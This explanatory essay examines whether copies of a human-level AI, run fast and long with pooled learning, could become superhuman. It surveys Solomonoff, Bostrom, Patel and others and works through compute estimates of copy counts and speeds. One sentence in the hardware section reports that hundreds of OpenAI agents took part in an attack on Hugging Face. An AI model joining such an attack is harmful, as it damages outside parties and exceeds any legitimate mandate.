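# Copying trained AI minds and running them for long periods: can accumulated learning make human-level AI superhuman?

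## What is the argument, and who has made it?

A human-level artificial intelligence would be a system that can do, and can learn to do, the intellectual work of a skilled person. Because it would be software, its owner could copy it, run it on faster machines and keep it running for longer than a human career. Since the 1980s, several writers have argued that these properties could let such a system get far ahead of a person without being cleverer, because it and its copies would have learned so much more.

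Suppose a company has trained one AI programmer. Its weights, the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, hold its lasting knowledge. The company saves them as a checkpoint, from which it can start as many running copies, or "instances", as its computers can handle. It starts 1,000, which are identical at first but grow apart as soon as they get different work. Each runs at ten times human speed, so in one calendar year it does as much thinking as a person does in ten. Calendar time multiplied by speed relative to a human is called subjective time. Together, the copies do 10,000 subjective years of programming in one calendar year, equal to 250 forty-year careers.

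How much a system retains from those years depends on where its lessons are stored. A language model works from its context, the text it has in view, and what it learns there disappears when the session ends unless someone saves it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts an interview podcast, described this happening when he wrote essays with a model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the industry's loose term for AI that matches people in all areas.) He would correct the model for four paragraphs until its suggestions became good, but when the session ended it lost what it had learned about his style. To keep such lessons, a system can store notes, records or skills outside its weights and read them back later, which is called external memory, or its owner can train the weights further. Continual learning means lasting improvement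 from experience after the main training, without the loss of earlier abilities. It can fail through catastrophic forgetting, when training on new material destroys old abilities, or through loss of plasticity, when a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new.

### The argument in steps

Its advocates usually state the argument in a sentence or two. Written out, it needs rather more:

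1. Someone builds a human-level AI, one that learns on the job as well as a skilled person does.
2. Its owner can start many copies from one checkpoint, each with everything the original had learned.
3. The copies can think faster than a person and go on for longer than a human career.
4. Each copy keeps learning all that time and keeps what it learned before.
5. What one copy learns can reach the others far more cheaply than they could learn it for themselves.
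6. The work supplies new lessons about as fast as the copies can absorb them.
7. Many copies with pooled learning can solve problems that one copy could not.
8. The copies go on working together towards the same ends.

Therefore the copies together, and perhaps any single copy that can draw on what all of them have learned, will come to know and do more than any human, even though their underlying ability to learn never rose above the human level.

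The phrase "more than any human being" is ambiguous. It may mean breadth, where one system has learned surgery, tax law and chip design, each to a good professional standard. No person has that range, but the system need not be better than the best surgeon at surgery. It may also mean depth, the ability to solve problems that no specialist could. If the copies can learn and share what they learn, breadth follows fairly directly, but depth requires a further assumption, for instance that knowledge of many trades produces ideas when it is held in one mind that it would not produce if spread over many.

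### Three gains that are easy to confuse

Not every version of the argument uses all eight premises, and much confusion comes from treating three different gains as one.

Copying saves on training. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a human child needs two or even three decades before starting productive work, and that in the United States the upbringing alone costs well over $200,000. That cost recurs for every new human programmer. An AI programmer is expensive to train, but only once, and each copy then costs only the hardware it runs on. An owner who can spread the training bill over thousands of copies can also afford to educate them much more deeply. Patel made this point in January 2025 in Dwarkesh Podcast's *What fully automated firms will look like*, giving as examples doctorates in every relevant field, decades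 of business cases, and familiarity with every system the firm relies on. None of this requires the copies to learn anything after release, but if they don't, no copy will ever know more than the original did.

By contrast, experience gathered in parallel is spread across the copies. The company's 1,000 programmers spend their year in 1,000 different code bases, and each finishes with ten years of experience, not the total of 10,000. Somebody has to bring together what they learned, by merging (combining the weights of separately trained copies into one network), by distillation (training one network to imitate the outputs of another) or by letting the copies read each other's notes. Until that happens, the company has 1,000 fairly experienced programmers, who are valuable but not superhuman.

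A third case would be a single mind with a very long history. Some lessons can only be learned in sequence. A programmer may have to work with a design for years before discovering what is wrong with it, and only then can start on a better one. At ten times human speed, one copy would need 1,000 calendar years to accumulate 10,000 subjective years of experience. To do so within one year, it would have to run at 10,000 times human speed.

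All these cases look alike in the usual arithmetic. Total experience is a product,

E = N × s × T,

where N is the number of copies, s their speed relative to a human and T the calendar time. A thousand copies at speed ten for a year give E = 10,000 years. So does one copy at speed ten for a thousand years, and so do 10,000 copies at human speed for one year.

E is the amount of thinking done, and it can grow without any growth in knowledge. A copy may forget a lesson or never pass it on, or a thousand copies may all learn the same thing. A toy calculation shows roughly how soon such duplication sets in. Suppose a trade consists of 10,000 equally likely lessons, and each copy meets one at random 10,000 times a year. After a year, one copy will have met about 63 per cent of the lessons, and ten copies that pool everything will have met practically all of them. In a group of a thousand, the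 other 990 copies account for 99 per cent of the experience but add almost no new lessons.

Real trades have rare cases as well as common ones, so extra copies would stay useful for longer than in this example, but nobody knows how much longer. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, had no measurements, but he expected each of the first 1,000 AI consultants to learn a great deal on the job and each of the next 1,000 to learn less. He doubted that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed. He would not be surprised if returns to the number of deployed copies followed a power law, as returns to computing power do in the training of language models.

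### From Solomonoff to Bostrom

Most parts of the argument were in print by 1985. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a theorist of machine inference, noted that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train but the next would be cheap, because the contents of its memory could be transferred rapidly to another machine. Once a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability existed, he thought it should take little more than ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, with a total capacity close to that of the world's computer scientists. In an afterthought, he added that two scientists who work more or less independently produce about twice as much as one, but that they produce far more when they communicate very well, even through a channel as narrow as speech. The parts of one large machine would have access to each other in full detail,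 so he expected scientific productivity to rise much faster than capacity, and he preferred two experts "in the same head" to two in the same room. This early form of the claim about depth rests on an analogy between scientists who communicate and the parts of a single machine.

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, introduced the term "speed explosion" to the academic literature and credited the idea to Solomonoff and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a speed explosion, human-level AIs design faster processors, then run on those processors and design the next generation sooner. If every doubling of speed takes two subjective years of work, the first takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop the process at some point. The speed explosion depends entirely on the AIs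 improving their own hardware, so it differs from the accumulation argument that its name might suggest. His footnote on a "population explosion", a fast-growing population of artificial AI researchers, comes closer to that argument.

Chalmers also did not count an increase in speed "with no other relevant changes" as an increase in intelligence, and he doubted that emulating a human brain would by itself lead beyond the human level. (A brain emulation is a hypothetical program that reproduces the working of a particular human brain.) He allowed that emulations on fast hardware or in large clusters might help to create something more intelligent, but that again means building a better mind. It is less clear whether a mind that became vastly more knowledgeable would count as more intelligent under his definition. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and ten thousand years of retained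 learning would presumably show in behaviour.

Two catalogues of such advantages followed. Sotala's, from 2012, covers uploads (his word for brain emulations) as well as AI built on other principles. It sorts their possible advantages over people under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning that a digital mind might escape. The accumulation argument draws chiefly on hardware and co-operation. Even a mind that runs only 10 per cent faster gains more than a month in a year. Extra processors help less reliably. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If nine tenths of the task can run in parallel, a thousand processors speed it up only about tenfold. Sotala adds that the extra processors may instead handle a larger problem in the same time.

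He writes that digital minds could pass skills to one another "to the extent that skills can be modularized", meaning that a skill can be taken out of one mind and fitted into another. He also thinks that skill transfer, good communication and perfect co-operation all depend to some degree on how easily people or the minds themselves can understand and modify a digital mind, and he leaves open how far any of them would be achieved.

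Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the basic point in a short piece called *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2009): a new copy of an artificial mind, unlike a newborn child, starts with all the knowledge its predecessors had accumulated. His 2014 book of the same title contains the list of digital minds' advantages that later writers cite most, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints it. Five of the ten advantages concern hardware. Processors switch about ten million times faster than neurons fire, signals travel at up to the speed of light (compared with 120 metres a second in a nerve fibre), and a computer can have more computing elements, more storage and a longer working life than a brain. These figures don't show how fast a whole artificial mind would think, which needs a separate estimate. The other five advantages concern software.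 People can edit a digital mind, duplicate it, give all the duplicates a common goal, let them share memories, and add modules for new kinds of thinking.

Bostrom's item on shared memory is a small version of the accumulation argument. A billion copies of one program could synchronise their databases periodically, so that every copy knew whatever any copy had learned in the past hour. But Bostrom says that transferring memories directly requires a standard format, which the first brain emulations would not have. They could copy themselves and learn as people do, but they could share what they learned only by the means people already use.

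The same book distinguishes three forms of superintelligence, which a reading-group guide, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains, according to Bostrom's definition as given on the EA Forum, an online discussion site. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. The guide compares the first two forms using the task of finding a fact on the internet. Someone who works at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only somewhat sooner than one.

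The company's programmers have speed and numbers, but nothing in the set-up gives them quality. Bostrom held that each of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. But the natural way for fast or numerous minds to reach quality is to build a better mind. Anyone who argues that they can reach it without redesign has to show that learning alone is enough.

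### Patel and Sutskever

The recent discussion owes most to Patel. His January 2025 essay, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, imagines a firm in which AIs do every job, from engineer to chief executive. He argues that people who expect human-level AI focus on how clever each model will be and overlook the collective advantages of being digital. A firm could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that had worked well together. A central model, called "mega-Sundar" after Google's chief executive, would send out specialised copies of itself and take in what they had learned, by reading summaries, exchanging the networks' internal representations or changing the weights directly. The firm could spend enormous sums on thinking through its most important decisions. It could also copy itself whole, which no human company has managed to do.

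Patel said he was 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. That figure covers the whole picture, and he gave no separate odds for pooled learning, on which most of it depends. His support for pooling comes mainly from human history, in which larger and better connected populations have produced more ideas. This is a reason to expect benefits if the copies can share what they know, but it is not evidence for the "perfect knowledge transfer" that Patel assumes in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He also defines the AIs there by what they can do, "basically anything any human can do", and leaves their ability to learn on the job implicit.

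By June, Patel had made that ability central to his argument. He wrote that today's models lack it, and he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn office work as easily as a person does. Once AI could learn this way, he argued, copies working throughout the economy could combine what they learned, and the model might quickly become, in effect, a superintelligence without further algorithmic progress.

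Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI and now head of SSI, in a November 2025 interview. Sutskever had remarked that by the usual definition a human is not an AGI, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He likened a first superintelligence to an eager, gifted fifteen-year-old who knows very little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever said yes. When Patel added that the learning algorithm would then go out into the world much as a worker joins an organisation, Sutskever said "Exactly".

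Only Patel took the further step. In the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he suggested that copies of one model might learn all the jobs at the same time and amalgamate the results, and that the model would then be functionally superintelligent "even without any sort of recursive self-improvement in software". People cannot merge their minds in this way, he said. Asked whether he expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment, Sutskever answered a somewhat different question. He thought rapid economic growth likely, though hard to predict in a big world whose parts move at different speeds. He neither accepted nor rejected the claim about pooled copies. The two men also used "superintelligence" in different senses. Sutskever had said yes to the word when it meant the untaught learner, while Patel meant the pool of everything the copies had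 since learned.

A little later, Patel argued that an AI whose copies pool what they learn must be physically possible, because humans show that such learning can exist, computers show that copying can, and we need only combine the two. But pooling is an extra requirement. Bostrom's first-generation emulations would combine human-like learning with copying and still could not swap memories. Neither brains nor ordinary computers show that a mind with human-like learning can pool what its copies learn.

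### How it differs from self-redesign

The better-known route from human-level to superhuman AI goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers reconstructs the argument step by step and says its most crucial assumption is a "proportionality thesis", that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If one generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the next only 5 per cent and the one after that 2.5 per cent, the gains shrink towards zero and the explosion doesn't happen.

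The accumulation argument does not need that thesis, because the mind learns more without changing how it learns. It does need some premises that Good's argument does not, most importantly that learning lasts and that copies can share what they learn.

The expected pace is different too, and Solomonoff's equations make this visible. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, machines included, *R* for the yearly spending on new machines and *x* for the computing power a dollar buys, with *c* and *x* both equal to 1 at the start:

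d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* *c*

In Solomonoff's model, spending adds machines, and computing gets cheaper faster when there are more researchers, human or artificial. He set *A* at about 0.173, so that a community of constant size would double the power per dollar every four years. With *R* = 0.1, the community becomes infinite after some eleven years, which Solomonoff took as a sign that the equations break down before then. If computing instead got cheaper at the old rate however many artificial researchers there were, the community would be a little over four times its original size after the same eleven years. The company's case has even less growth, because the number of copies and their speed are fixed, so each year adds the same 10,000 subjective years.

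In practice the two processes would be hard to separate. The 1,000 programmers could work on improving AI, and Patel himself presented self-improvement and pooled learning as two things that might happen to the same learner. Merging also modifies a mind, since it rewrites the weights, even if it leaves the method of learning alone. But the claim that learning alone would suffice has to hold even if the method of learning never changes, and there is an old objection to it. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, in *Technological Singularity* (1993), called a human-equivalent mind that merely thinks fast "weak superhumanity", and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He also thought that a mind of unchanging capacity would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years.

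Humans, unlike dogs, have built on their technology and organisation for millennia while, as Sotala notes, the core of the human brain stayed the same. So a species with a fixed ability to learn can advance a great deal. But that progress came from billions of people who lived short lives, started with no memories, and learned only part of what their elders knew, whereas Vinge was worried about a single mind that keeps going indefinitely.

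## How many copies of a human-level AI could run, and how fast?

The number of copies an owner could run is its total computing power divided by the amount one copy uses at a given speed. Published estimates range from about 100,000 copies to several hundred million. Most use some version of this calculation, so they differ mainly because their inputs differ.

### Computing power divided by what one copy uses

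A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one token, it performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters (also called weights), so a network with *P* parameters needs about 2*P* operations per token. Many large networks use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case *P* counts only those.

A copy that produces *r* tokens a second needs 2*Pr* operations a second. If the owner's chips can do *C* operations a second on paper, and achieve a fraction *u* of that in practice, the number of copies is

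N = *uC* / (2*Pr*).

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts human thinking speed at around 380 words a minute. That is about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, or a little over eight a second. If we round this up to ten, a copy that produces 100 tokens a second would think ten times as fast as a person.

Write *h* for the human rate and s = *r*/*h* for a copy's speed relative to a person, and the formula becomes

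N × s = *uC* / (2*Ph*).

The right-hand side is the number of subjective years the hardware yields in one calendar year. The owner can run many slow copies or a few fast ones, but this choice affects the total because it changes *u* a great deal on real chips.

### Why the training hardware can run so many copies

Training costs more per token than running. After each pass forward through the network, the training procedure works backwards to find how each parameter should change, and the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one. For a simple dense network, which uses all its parameters on every token, that makes about 6*P* operations per token in training against 2*P* in use. Training on *D* tokens costs 6*PD* operations, and with the same number of operations the finished network could process

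6*PD* / 2*P* = 3*D* tokens.

The parameter count cancels out of the estimate of how many copies could run. A bigger network takes more compute to run, but it also took proportionally more to train, so whoever trained it has more hardware to run it on.

If a developer trains a network on 30 trillion tokens, the same number of operations would let the trained network process 90 trillion. A copy running continuously at ten tokens a second uses about 315 million tokens a year, so 90 trillion tokens are enough for about 285,000 copy-years. If the training run took three months, the same hardware can process 90 trillion tokens every three months, enough to run about 1.1 million copies at once.

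Developers usually increase a model's parameters and training tokens together. If a later run used ten times as many of each, it would take a hundred times the operations. If that run still took three months, then by the same reasoning its hardware could run ten times as many copies. The number of copies would therefore grow with each generation of models, but more slowly than the hardware.

The example leaves out several factors, some that would raise the number of copies and some that would lower it. Chips run less efficiently when generating text than when training models. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that training achieves 40 per cent of the chips' rated speed, while Epoch AI assumes 5 to 30 per cent for running models. At 40 per cent in training and 10 per cent in use, the 1.1 million copies become about 285,000. Long contexts reduce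 the number further, because each copy needs memory for the text it is processing.

Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever worked, has the opposite effect. It takes a lot of computing without adding to the 30 trillion tokens of training text. A developer that used as much computing for it as for the original training, and did both in the same three months, would need twice the hardware and could run twice as many copies.

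Hidden reasoning is harder to allow for. Current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and these tokens take as much computation as any others. Epoch AI looked at software tasks on which METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had compared models with people. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 28 to 280 tokens per second of human work, compared with the ten assumed in the example. On this measure, the 1.1 million copies would do the work of roughly 41,000 to 410,000 people.

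Copies also look slower when speed is measured by work done. A copy that writes 100 tokens a second seems to think ten times as fast as a person, but it would need between 17 minutes and nearly three hours to finish the one-hour task. So it might be a few times faster than a person or a few times slower.

The formula also leaves out the computation a copy would need to keep learning as it runs. If a copy trained on every token it processed, it would need at least 6*P* operations per token, and the same hardware would support at most a third as many copies.

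### What the published estimates assume

The largest figure comes from Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which imagines a system, developed around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely can do. His definition does not mention learning on the job. Karnofsky drew on a report by Ajeya Cotra that used the human brain as a guide to future computing needs. He assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ operations and running it would take 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the training hardware could run several hundred million copies for a year each.

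That is over a thousand times the 285,000 copy-years of the worked example, and the increase comes entirely from training on more tokens, not from the size of the network. At ten tokens a second, 10¹⁴ operations a second would run a network of 5 trillion active parameters. Training such a network with 10³⁰ operations would take about 33 quadrillion tokens, about 1,100 times as many as in the example. A developer could not find that much text and would have to generate most of it, or spend the operations on practice. No one is close to having the hardware either. OpenAI would have needed about 23 years to do 10³⁰ operations on all the hardware it had at the end of 2025, based on Dean's 40 per cent and the fleet size in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

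Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also starts from the training hardware. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines "powerful AI" partly as a system whose developer could use the resources that trained it to run "millions of instances", each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He adds that the physical world, or the software the copies work with, may limit them. He is describing the clusters that companies were planning for about 2027 and an AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, which is well beyond human-level.

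Amodei does not derive his numbers, but the formula shows what they would require. A million copies at ten times human speed would produce 100 million tokens a second, about nine times the output of the hardware in the worked example. At a hundred times human speed, they would produce nearly ninety times as much as that hardware. Under the 6-to-2 rule, a three-month training run would have to cover 260 trillion tokens to need enough hardware for the lower speed, and 2.6 quadrillion for the higher. Heavy reinforcement learning could make up part of the difference, since it increases the hardware needed for training without adding text. On these assumptions, the lower end of Amodei's range looks within reach, but millions of copies at a hundred times human speed would need far more hardware per parameter than the example has.

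Dean estimates how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027 on the 6 per cent of its computing power that he expects it to set aside for them. He thinks the company would not want to set aside more, because research labour would by then be plentiful and computing power for experiments scarce. His main estimate is about 1 million copies running at 50 times human speed by the end of the year.

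These copies are superintelligent, and they run on a specialised chip that did not exist when Dean wrote and that he expects AI to help design. His model also shrinks during the year, from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion, even as it gets better. His figure comparable to estimates for human-level AI is the one for the first quarter of 2027, when he still puts the model at about the level of a median human researcher. For that quarter he gives 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second, or roughly 20 times human speed. For the last quarter, his table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, less than half the output of the headline figure. The table shows averages over the quarter and the headline figure is for the end of it, which may explain some of the gap. Dean calls the division of the company's computing power a best guess, and says that this part of the forecast depends heavily on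 the scenario's rapid progress.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run at the time. It put OpenAI's hardware for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips and assumed that GPT-5 had between 50 and 300 billion active parameters. It arrived at about 19 trillion tokens a day, both from the hardware and, separately, from the number of messages users send. That would be enough for 80 million digital workers at the human rate of 240,000 tokens per working day, or between 2.4 and 24 million at the rate GPT-5 needed on METR's tasks.

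Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Each digital worker represents eight hours of work a day, so 7 million would equal about 2.3 million copies running around the clock. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, and Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

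The estimate for the same hardware is very different if one assumes that a copy needs as many operations per second as a human brain. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, a figure that Epoch AI calls highly uncertain, OpenAI could have run around 100,000 copies. With Karnofsky's figure of 10¹⁴, it could have run a million. Nobody knows whether a human-level AI would need as much computing as a brain, more, or far less, so this method does little to reduce the uncertainty.

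| Estimate | Copies | Speed | Hardware | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold Takes | several hundred million, for a year | about human | that of a 10³⁰-operation training run | any remote work |
| Amodei | millions | 10–100 times human | that of a training run, about 2027 | better than Nobel laureates in most fields |
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | about 20 times human | 6 per cent of a leading company's | research at about the human median |
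| Dean, end of 2027 | about 1 million | 50 times human | 6 per cent of a leading company's | superintelligent research |
| Epoch AI, by tokens | 7 million workers | eight-hour working days | OpenAI's for running models, 2025 | only what models could then do |
| Epoch AI, by brain | about 100,000 | human | the same | assumed equal to a person |

All these estimates would be too high if the first human-level system reached that level only by reasoning at great length. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, on tasks it can manage, costs $1 to $10 for debugging that would take an engineer an hour and cost $50 to $100. But a system at the edge of its ability may need vastly more tokens.

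Suppose that running one copy of an AI that matches a top expert cost $3,000 an hour at first, ten times what the expert charges. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is $5.7 million an hour, enough to run about 1,900 copies at once if all of it went to them. Because the copies could work around the clock, they would work as many hours as about 8,000 people. If the cost then fell twentyfold within a year, as it might with better methods, the same budget would pay for 38,000 copies. So human-level AI could be scarce when it arrives, with too few copies to pool much experience, and become plentiful soon afterwards.

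### Why speed costs more than numbers

A model writes one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. When a single copy is running, the chip has to fetch the weights from memory for every token, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. In training, the whole text is already available, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it fetches the weights.

The remedy is batching. The chip fetches the weights once and uses them to produce the next token of many copies, which can share the weights because theirs are identical. They cannot share their caches, the intermediate results that each copy stores about its own context to avoid recomputing them. If *W* is the size of the weights, *K* the size of one copy's cache, *B* the number of copies in the batch and *M* the amount of data the chip can fetch per second (its memory bandwidth), each copy produces

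*r* = *M* / (*W* + *BK*) tokens a second.

Dean works this out for his imagined 2027 chip, which can fetch 720 terabytes a second from memory. The weights of a network with 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, and each copy's cache takes up about 25 gigabytes with 20,000 tokens of context. The chip's memory has room for 440 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. By the same formula, a copy running alone would produce 143 tokens a second, so running all 440 together slows each one to about a third of that speed.

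To go faster, the owner has to spread the weights over several chips, each of which fetches its own part at the same time. In Dean's fast arrangement, ten chips serve ten copies at 1,350 tokens a second. He compares the two extremes on 1,000 chips:

- 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, or 4.5 times human speed
- 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second, or 135 times human speed

Running each copy thirty times faster leaves the owner with only one in 440 of the copies. The larger group gets through about 2 million subjective years in a calendar year, while the thousand fast copies get through only 135,000. This comparison favours speed, because Dean assumes that the links between the ten chips cause no delay. Adding more chips per copy would eventually stop increasing its speed, because the chips would spend their time waiting for data from one another.

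Context length matters as much as speed here. In Dean's example, a copy with 200,000 tokens in context instead of 20,000 would need ten times the cache, so the chip would have room for only 44 copies. Counting only operations leaves out the memory a copy would need to keep years of notes in context.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) makes a more generous assumption about brain emulations, that the cost of running one is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed up to a million times. A thousand emulations at human speed would then cost the same as one at a thousand times human speed, a speed he considers typical of the society he describes. If Dean's language models followed Hanson's rule, running thirty times as fast would leave nearly 15,000 copies, not 1,000.

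A plausible cause of the difference is that a brain consists of billions of slow cells that all work at once. An engineer could therefore speed up an emulation by giving each processor a smaller piece of it, at least until signals between the pieces took too long. Hanson expects emulation hardware to be highly parallel for this reason. But nobody has built an emulation, so we can only guess whether the proportional rule would hold over twelve orders of magnitude.

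Emulations would also lose the main efficiency gain that language models get, which comes from batching. Batching works because the copies share one set of weights, but two emulations of the same person would begin to differ as soon as their simulated brains learned different things. Language model copies that stored their lessons in their own weights would have the same problem. Dean's chip holds 440 copies that share weights but could hold only three with separate weights, at about the same speed, so 1,000 chips would run 3,000 copies instead of 440,000.

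This is a serious problem for the accumulation argument, because the largest population figures apply to copies whose weights don't change. An owner could keep most of the saving by storing each copy's lessons in notes, or in a small set of extra weights on top of the shared ones. It could also combine the copies' learning in a few central training runs and send the updated weights to all of them. All of these methods restrict how a copy can learn, and they are more complicated than letting each copy learn separately, as a person does.

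### The hardware that exists

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that, among leading developers, OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. OpenAI had 386,000 a year earlier and 103,000 a year before that, so its computing power roughly quadrupled each year.

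The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the larger ones. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how analysts used Nvidia's sales to convert this into chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending gave 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure is weaker because it starts from an internal OpenAI memo estimating Anthropic's capacity.

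OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run models and the other half for research and training. An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If half the fleet ran a model with 150 billion active parameters (within the range Epoch AI gave for GPT-5) at 10 per cent of the chips' rated speed, it would produce about 570 million tokens a second. That is enough for 57 million copies at ten tokens a second each. At the rate GPT-5 needed tokens on METR's tasks, however, the same output would equal only 2 to 20 million people working without a break.

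If the model had 10 trillion parameters, the size Dean assumes for early 2027, the number of copies would fall from 57 million to about 860,000. The size of the first human-level model is unknown, and the estimated number of copies varies nearly seventyfold across this range of sizes. Uncertainty about OpenAI's chips changes the estimate by less than a factor of two.

In May 2026, Epoch AI cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year, which suggests another quadrupling in H100 equivalents. OpenAI would then have about 7 million, the number Dean had projected for his leading company in early 2027. His hardware forecast has held up well so far, but that is little evidence for his assumptions about the models themselves.

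The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so they can keep growing at that pace for a few years by taking a larger share. Epoch AI expects them to grow more slowly after that unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth, because spending on chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year.

The reported numbers of copies working on one job are much smaller than these capacities. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (copies that act on their own with software tools) took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem and solved it in a few days. If each had written 100 tokens a second, together they would have used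 about 0.2 per cent of the 570 million tokens a second that OpenAI's hardware could produce at the end of 2025. At least for models of today's size, chip supply does not prevent such teams from being a hundred times larger.

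## Would a mind keep improving over centuries of subjective time?

A single copy running at 135 times human speed, as in Dean's fast arrangement, would get through 1,000 subjective years in about seven and a half calendar years. That equals 25 forty-year careers in a row, with no successor to train between them. How much the copy would gain depends partly on whether it spent the time on one field or many, and on whether a mind can keep learning for that long.

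### One field: the practice curve

People get faster at a task as they repeat it, but each further gain takes more practice than the last. Psychologists often describe this with a power law,

T = T₁ × *n*^(−*b*),

where T₁ is the time a task takes after one year of practice, *n* is the number of years of practice and *b* sets how steeply the time falls. The exponent varies from task to task. If it is 0.3, ten times as much practice halves the time, because 10^(−0.3) is almost exactly one half. A task that takes an hour after one year would then shrink as follows:

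| Practice | Time for the task |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 minutes |
| 10 years | 30 minutes |
| 40 years | 20 minutes |
| 100 years | 15 minutes |
| 1,000 years | 7.5 minutes |

The 90 years between year 10 and year 100 increase the mind's speed by the same factor as the nine years between year 1 and year 10. After 1,000 years, the mind would be about 2.6 times as fast as a veteran of 40 years. Running a copy of the veteran on hardware 2.6 times as fast would achieve the same result immediately. If ten minutes of the original hour were spent on something practice cannot shorten, such as waiting for a program to compile, the mind would be only about 1.6 times as fast as the veteran.

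The curve describes speed at a familiar kind of task, which is only part of expertise. A long life might also add depth, because some lessons have to be learned in sequence, and a single mind could build on its earlier lessons without losing anything by passing them to someone else. Human careers are too short to show how much depth this would add.

Experts also may not keep improving for as long as the curve suggests. Lemire (2015), a computer scientist, sees very little difference between five and twenty years of programming in Java, though he gives no measurements. With an exponent of 0.3, a programmer with twenty years of experience should need a third less time per task than one with five, so either the curve flattens early in programming or Lemire underrates the difference.

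A plateau is hard to interpret even when researchers measure the same people repeatedly. In *Detection of Age-Related Cognitive Decline Over Short Time Frames*, participants took four rounds of tests on pairs of faces and names over an average of 2.8 years. Their mean response time fell from 2.63 seconds in the first round to 2.47 in the second, and was 2.46 in the last two. They may have run out of things to learn, or they may have kept improving slightly while ageing slowed them by the same amount.

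People in some of the most demanding fields peak early. In *Worried about turning 60?*, the psychologist Gignac (2025) writes that chess champions are rarely at their best after 40 and that mathematicians often make their most significant contributions by their mid-thirties. *Stability or Change?*, a chapter in a Macmillan psychology textbook, contrasts mathematicians and scientists with authors, historians and philosophers, who tend to do their best work at other ages. A chess champion has practised more by 50 than by 35, so something must be outweighing the extra practice. If it is biological ageing, an artificial mind could avoid it.

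### Many fields: the burden of knowledge

Starting a new field puts a learner back on the steep part of the practice curve. Suppose the copy spent its 1,000 years on 100 fields, ten years in each. By the figures above, it would work a quarter as fast in each field as a mind that spent all 1,000 years on it, but in all 100 fields it would be as fast as a person with ten years' experience. Someone with a forty-year career could reach that level in only four.

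The economist Benjamin Jones has argued that this limit matters more as knowledge grows. Innovators have to learn what others know before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps increasing. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or specialise more narrowly, which makes them depend on colleagues for everything else. Jones called this the "burden of knowledge". In a 2009 study of American patents, he found that inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams.

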